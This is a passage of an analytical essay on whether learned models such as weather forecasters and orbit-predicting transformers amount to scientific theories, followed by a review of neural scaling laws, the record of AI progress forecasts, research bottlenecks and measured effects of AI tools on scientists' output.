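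Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less, because the model could apply what it had learned from storms in another. The same seems to have happened with the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, but the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the models had probably learned from similar storms elsewhere, and found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones.

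A learned model can predict an event that is new to a place if its training data include the same process elsewhere, so global data help a great deal. West's warning applies more to events stronger than any of their kind in the training data. These are much harder to predict, at least for the models that Sun and colleagues tested, though the equations of fluid motion still apply to them. Many learned models also depend on theory because they train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model.

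DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without a theory of how they fold. According to Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist*, its developers trained it on more than 150,000 proteins with experimentally determined structures, so biologists had already chosen what to measure.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Nobody has a complete theory of protein folding, so it is hard to check whether AlphaFold has learned one. Planetary motion is easier to check, because physicists already have a theory of it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on 10 million sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than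 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that matched the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance at all. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

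The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes. Even then, the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all it was originally trained to do.

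Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing the assumptions built into the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

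With 100 past positions, the network's internal values closely matched the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, which Kepler used to describe planetary motion. With only two positions, they matched the gravitational force almost exactly. Liu and colleagues chose two because Newton's equation needs only a planet's position and velocity, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both.

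The version that saw 100 positions also predicted better over long periods, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the Keplerian version over the Newtonian one. This strongly supports West's distinction between predicting a pattern and explaining it. But Liu and colleagues only speculated, and did not show, that the Newtonian version would be better at predicting situations unlike its training data. Predicting such situations is the main practical reason to want a mechanism.

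### Whether a trained model is a theory

In *Billion-Parameter Theories* (March 2026), the essayist Sean Linehan argues that people should change their idea of what a theory is. He accepts that short equations worked for falling objects and gases, but doubts they will work for economies or the climate. He also criticises complexity science, the Santa Fe Institute's field, because its principles describe systems without helping anyone to change them. Knowing that a system follows a power law tells you the general shape of what will happen, but not the details.

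Linehan thinks a large language model does better. It is far smaller than the body of human language it represents, and people can use it to make predictions and to ask what would happen if conditions were different, so he considers it a very large theory of language. He adds that the numbers learned in training will always be specific to one system, but the architecture that learns them might be short and universal, like a traditional theory.

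This is a serious challenge to West, who concedes that cities and markets may not follow short equations. If they don't, a large model might be the best possible account of them. Linehan's criticism also applies to West's scaling laws, which predict how many patents a city of a given size should have but give little guidance on how to get more.

Linehan's argument is weak in its appeal to a universal architecture. Newton's law of gravitation is informative because it rules out nearly every way that planets could move. An architecture that can learn any system rules out very little, so it is not a theory of any particular system. In the orbit experiments, transformers ended up with nonsense laws, ellipses or gravitational forces, depending on how the researchers set them up.

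In the 1990s Coveney used what people would now call big data methods to predict how long cement slurries take to thicken from the infrared spectra of the dry powder. The method worked well enough to become a commercial product, but Coveney and colleagues wrote that it brought him no closer to understanding the mechanism, and so did not help him design new materials. The model was a theory of cement by Linehan's standard but not by West's, because nothing else followed from it.

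David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, prefers to keep prediction and understanding separate. In his essay *At the Limits of Thought* (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020), he wrote that machines were producing practical predictions that seemed to go beyond what people can understand. In his view, understanding offers causal stories and prediction gives people what they want, and scientists now had to choose which mattered more. This fits West's hope for coarse-grained theories, with detailed forecasts left to other methods.

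Krakauer and his colleague Christopher Kempes went further in *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026). They argued that even if machines could solve every practical problem in science, scientists would still have plenty to do, because science aims at understanding. If aliens arrived with all the answers, people might need generations to learn them. Kempes and Krakauer compared science to chess, which is more popular than ever although computers have long been unbeatable, and to marathons, which people still run although cars are much faster.

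These comparisons are good evidence that people will go on doing science for its own sake, but they do not establish West's claim that people need a theory to make good predictions or decisions. If machines could solve every practical problem without theories, West would be wrong even if Kempes and Krakauer were right. Their better argument is that nobody can foresee the long-term benefits of understanding something, so a society that funded only useful predictions might miss discoveries it would have wanted.

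### Machines that produce theories

Coveney and colleagues also doubted that computers would discover deep laws. They called the results so far "limited" and "unconvincing", and repeated Dougherty's earlier question of whether anyone really believed that data mining could produce general relativity. Since then, AI has done theoretical work of a different kind.

Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof in October 2026 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles only half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap",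 is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and their colleagues on the committee said that the earlier human work the proof built on had not received proper credit.

The proof is hard to describe as fitting a curve to data, but it also differs from finding a law of nature. A proof shows that a conclusion must follow from definitions and axioms, so a computer can check every step without any measurements, whereas a law of nature has to agree with observations, and many different formulas can agree with the same ones. Physicists had proposed this kind of theory in the 1950s and had spent decades testing the fuller version that includes quarks. The AI did not discover the pure theory, but it proved that the theory was well defined.

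Computers have also found laws in data. Liu and colleagues list several "AI physicist" programs that recovered known equations from measurements or simulations. Most relied on strong assumptions, such as that the law is short or has certain symmetries. In 2023, one team recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a neural network whose architecture it had modified for the task. Liu and colleagues' own network needed weaker assumptions, but it did not write down an equation. They found the gravitational force inside it because they already knew what to look for. They say that a fully independent AI physicist would have to search its own internal values for simple relationships and state them as laws.

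## What the argument implies for forecasts of AI's effect on science

West accepts extrapolation over short periods but wants long-term forecasts to be based on a mechanism. He has not applied this rule to AI himself, but it suggests that a trend in what AI can do is a fair guide to the next year or so. A forecast of science in 2035 would also need an account of what drives the trend and how better AI leads to discoveries.

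### Neural scaling laws

The most regular pattern in AI is the neural scaling law, a measured relation between a model's prediction error and its size, training data or computing power. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its error falls steadily as developers enlarge the model and give it more text. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

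L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the average error, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so doubling the parameters cuts the part of the error that depends on N by about 21 percent.

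This is a regularity like Kepler's laws. It summarises hundreds of training runs in one line, but it does not explain why α is 0.34 or predict whether a different type of network would have the same exponent.

An earlier law of this kind misled developers. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.73. By this law, a developer with 100 times the computing power should build a model about 29 times larger (100^0.73) and train it on only about 3.5 times as much text.

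Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5. By their estimate, 100 times the computing power calls for 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text. They tested this by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. They trained it on more than four times as much text, with about the same computing power, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

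The mistake was partly the kind that West warns about. Kaplan and colleagues had studied models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and developers relied on the result for models more than 100 times larger. But better experiments, rather than a theory, corrected the law and explained the error. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and traced the error to three details, one of which was that the original count left out computation in the network's last layer.

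Theories of why the laws hold have since progressed. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the idea that a network represents more features of language than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. In their model, the resulting error is inversely proportional to the network's width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the error falls roughly as N^(−1/3). The measured exponent is close to this, at 0.34.

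Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, predicted the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict as the context gets longer. Their predictions agreed with measurements on small models. Their method is closer to what West means by a theory, because it gives the exponent without fitting it to the error curve. But these theories are about average error, and neither predicts which scientific tasks a model with a given error can do.

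### The record of recent forecasts

Forecasters have usually relied on trends in benchmark scores instead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

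| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
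| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers (median): about 2054 | Apparently a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other important problems by October |

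Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but still too pessimistic in expecting AI to need until 2030 to reach 97 percent. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Todd's explanation of the errors counts against West's argument. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so extending it would have given more accurate forecasts than Todd's judgement did.

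Even a simple trend line involves choices, though. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in one period. Three periods later, it will be 10 percent if it keeps gaining two points each period, but 32 percent if it keeps doubling. Todd says forecasters should have expected something closer to doubling. That is an assumption about how benchmarks behave, and the first two scores fit either pattern.

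At least one reasoned model also did well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, although it underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. The record therefore does not show that trend lines beat reasoned models. The forecasters who expected progress to slow down did worst.

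Eighteen months is also a short period by West's standard, and AI research now has the kind of feedback that makes him distrust long-term extrapolation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. They all now think that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Even the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

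Feedback makes the shape of a trend much more important. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) notes that people disagree about whether the length of task AI can complete grows exponentially or faster, and that the answer can change predictions enormously. Yet the two trends can be almost impossible to distinguish in noisy data over a few doublings. If every doubling takes four months, three take a year. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, three take about 11 months.

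But 12 doublings, enough to reach tasks that take a person about six years, take 48 months in the first case and 29 in the second, where the curve becomes infinite after 40 months. This is the best argument for applying West's rule to AI, because the same measurements fit both curves and only knowledge of the mechanism could help a forecaster choose between them.

### From benchmark scores to discoveries

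AI-produced proofs of open problems have shown that in mathematics the gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas is small. Todd had expected a larger one. Unlike proofs, most scientific results depend on experiments or other slow steps, and even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not show how much those steps will hold science back.

The effect of a slow step is easy to calculate. If a share p of a project consists of physical work that AI cannot speed up, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole project becomes

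1/(p + (1 − p)/s)

times faster. Suppose p is 40 percent. Making everything else ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 2.2, and making it a hundred times faster raises this only to 2.5. Past a certain point, better AI contributes very little unless it also speeds up the experiments.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) models such bottlenecks in more detail and analyzes about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the model estimates that if AI did every non-physical step of research and budgets stayed the same, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics. It would rise only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40 percent of researchers' time. That is somewhat more than the simple formula gives, presumably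 because the model lets researchers change how they divide their money and effort.

With present AI and widespread adoption, the model gives a factor of 1.96 for computing and 1.41 for chemistry. Park (2026) emphasises in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, that these are scenarios rather than forecasts. The model does not fully account for the cost of equipment or the quality of hypotheses, so it is a better guide to how many projects scientists could finish than to how much they would discover.

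Checking results is another bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT and found that users followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance to check or revise the answer, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

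West's point about knowing which questions to ask also applies to these forecasts. The scientists in Anthropic's survey considered generating ideas the most important activity for discovery, but it accounted for only 4.2 percent of research sessions in Claude and 2.1 percent in Claude Code, its programming tool. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports more generally that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest.

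The physicist Matthew Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude, and Claude found links between calculations in physics and questions in ecology, population genetics and other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that these links were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, and that specialists had to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. This supports West's argument for present systems, but the argument may not hold for later ones. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.

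The supply of data may be harder to change. According to Park, gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of Claude sessions, and researchers use Claude less where data must be collected physically, as in clinical work. Even if AI analyses existing measurements faster, researchers will eventually need new ones.

### Measured effects on science

The largest study of AI's effect on scientists, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest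 that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data. If so, AI could increase the number of papers while making some kinds of discovery less likely.

The threefold difference is a correlation, so West's warning applies to it. Ambitious scientists with large research groups may publish more and adopt new tools sooner. An experiment can separate this explanation from an effect of the tools themselves, and Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, and gave a random 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. It then surveyed them and a control group for six months.

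The scientists with access were more likely to use AI to clean data (34 percent against 25 percent in the control group) and to check whether their results were robust (39 against 28). After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. However, Anthropic found that social scientists who had chosen to adopt coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not.

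Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. The trial also covered one tool and one group of fields, while Hao and colleagues looked at many kinds of AI across the natural sciences. Even so, the trial is better evidence of what access to AI causes, and so far it shows an increase in work started but not in work finished.

### Expectations for 2030 and beyond

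Long-range expectations differ widely. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff, but only 39 percent of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic also asked 528 scientists, most of them in the life and health sciences and already familiar with AI, when AI would be able to carry out entire research projects on its own. According to Radar Digital, about 40 percent expected this by 2030 and about 64 percent by 2035, while 16 percent thought it would never happen.

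These figures are hard to compare because the questions differ. AI might make a great discovery while people run the experiments, but in an independent project AI would do every step itself. AI could also complete many ordinary projects without ever making a great discovery. Neither question covers how many discoveries AI will make, which depends on the bottlenecks as well as on AI's ability.

The survey by Sacher and colleagues suggests why people disagree. Staff and the public saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment, but they differed over how capable AI would become and how much time it would save. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into the same economic model, the median forecast of US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for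 the staff. The same theory can therefore produce very different forecasts when people's inputs differ this much.

West's own long-range forecast, that growth must end in collapse unless innovations come ever faster, does start from a mechanism, but it is harder to score than Todd's forecasts. If growth with an exponent β above 1 starts at a rate of g a year, the growing quantity becomes infinite after 1/[(β − 1)g] years. At 2 percent a year, that is 333 years for an exponent of 1.15, but 250 for 1.2 and 500 for 1.1, so a small error in the exponent changes the date greatly. West also gives no rule for deciding which innovations count as major, so it is hard to tell whether they are arriving fast enough.
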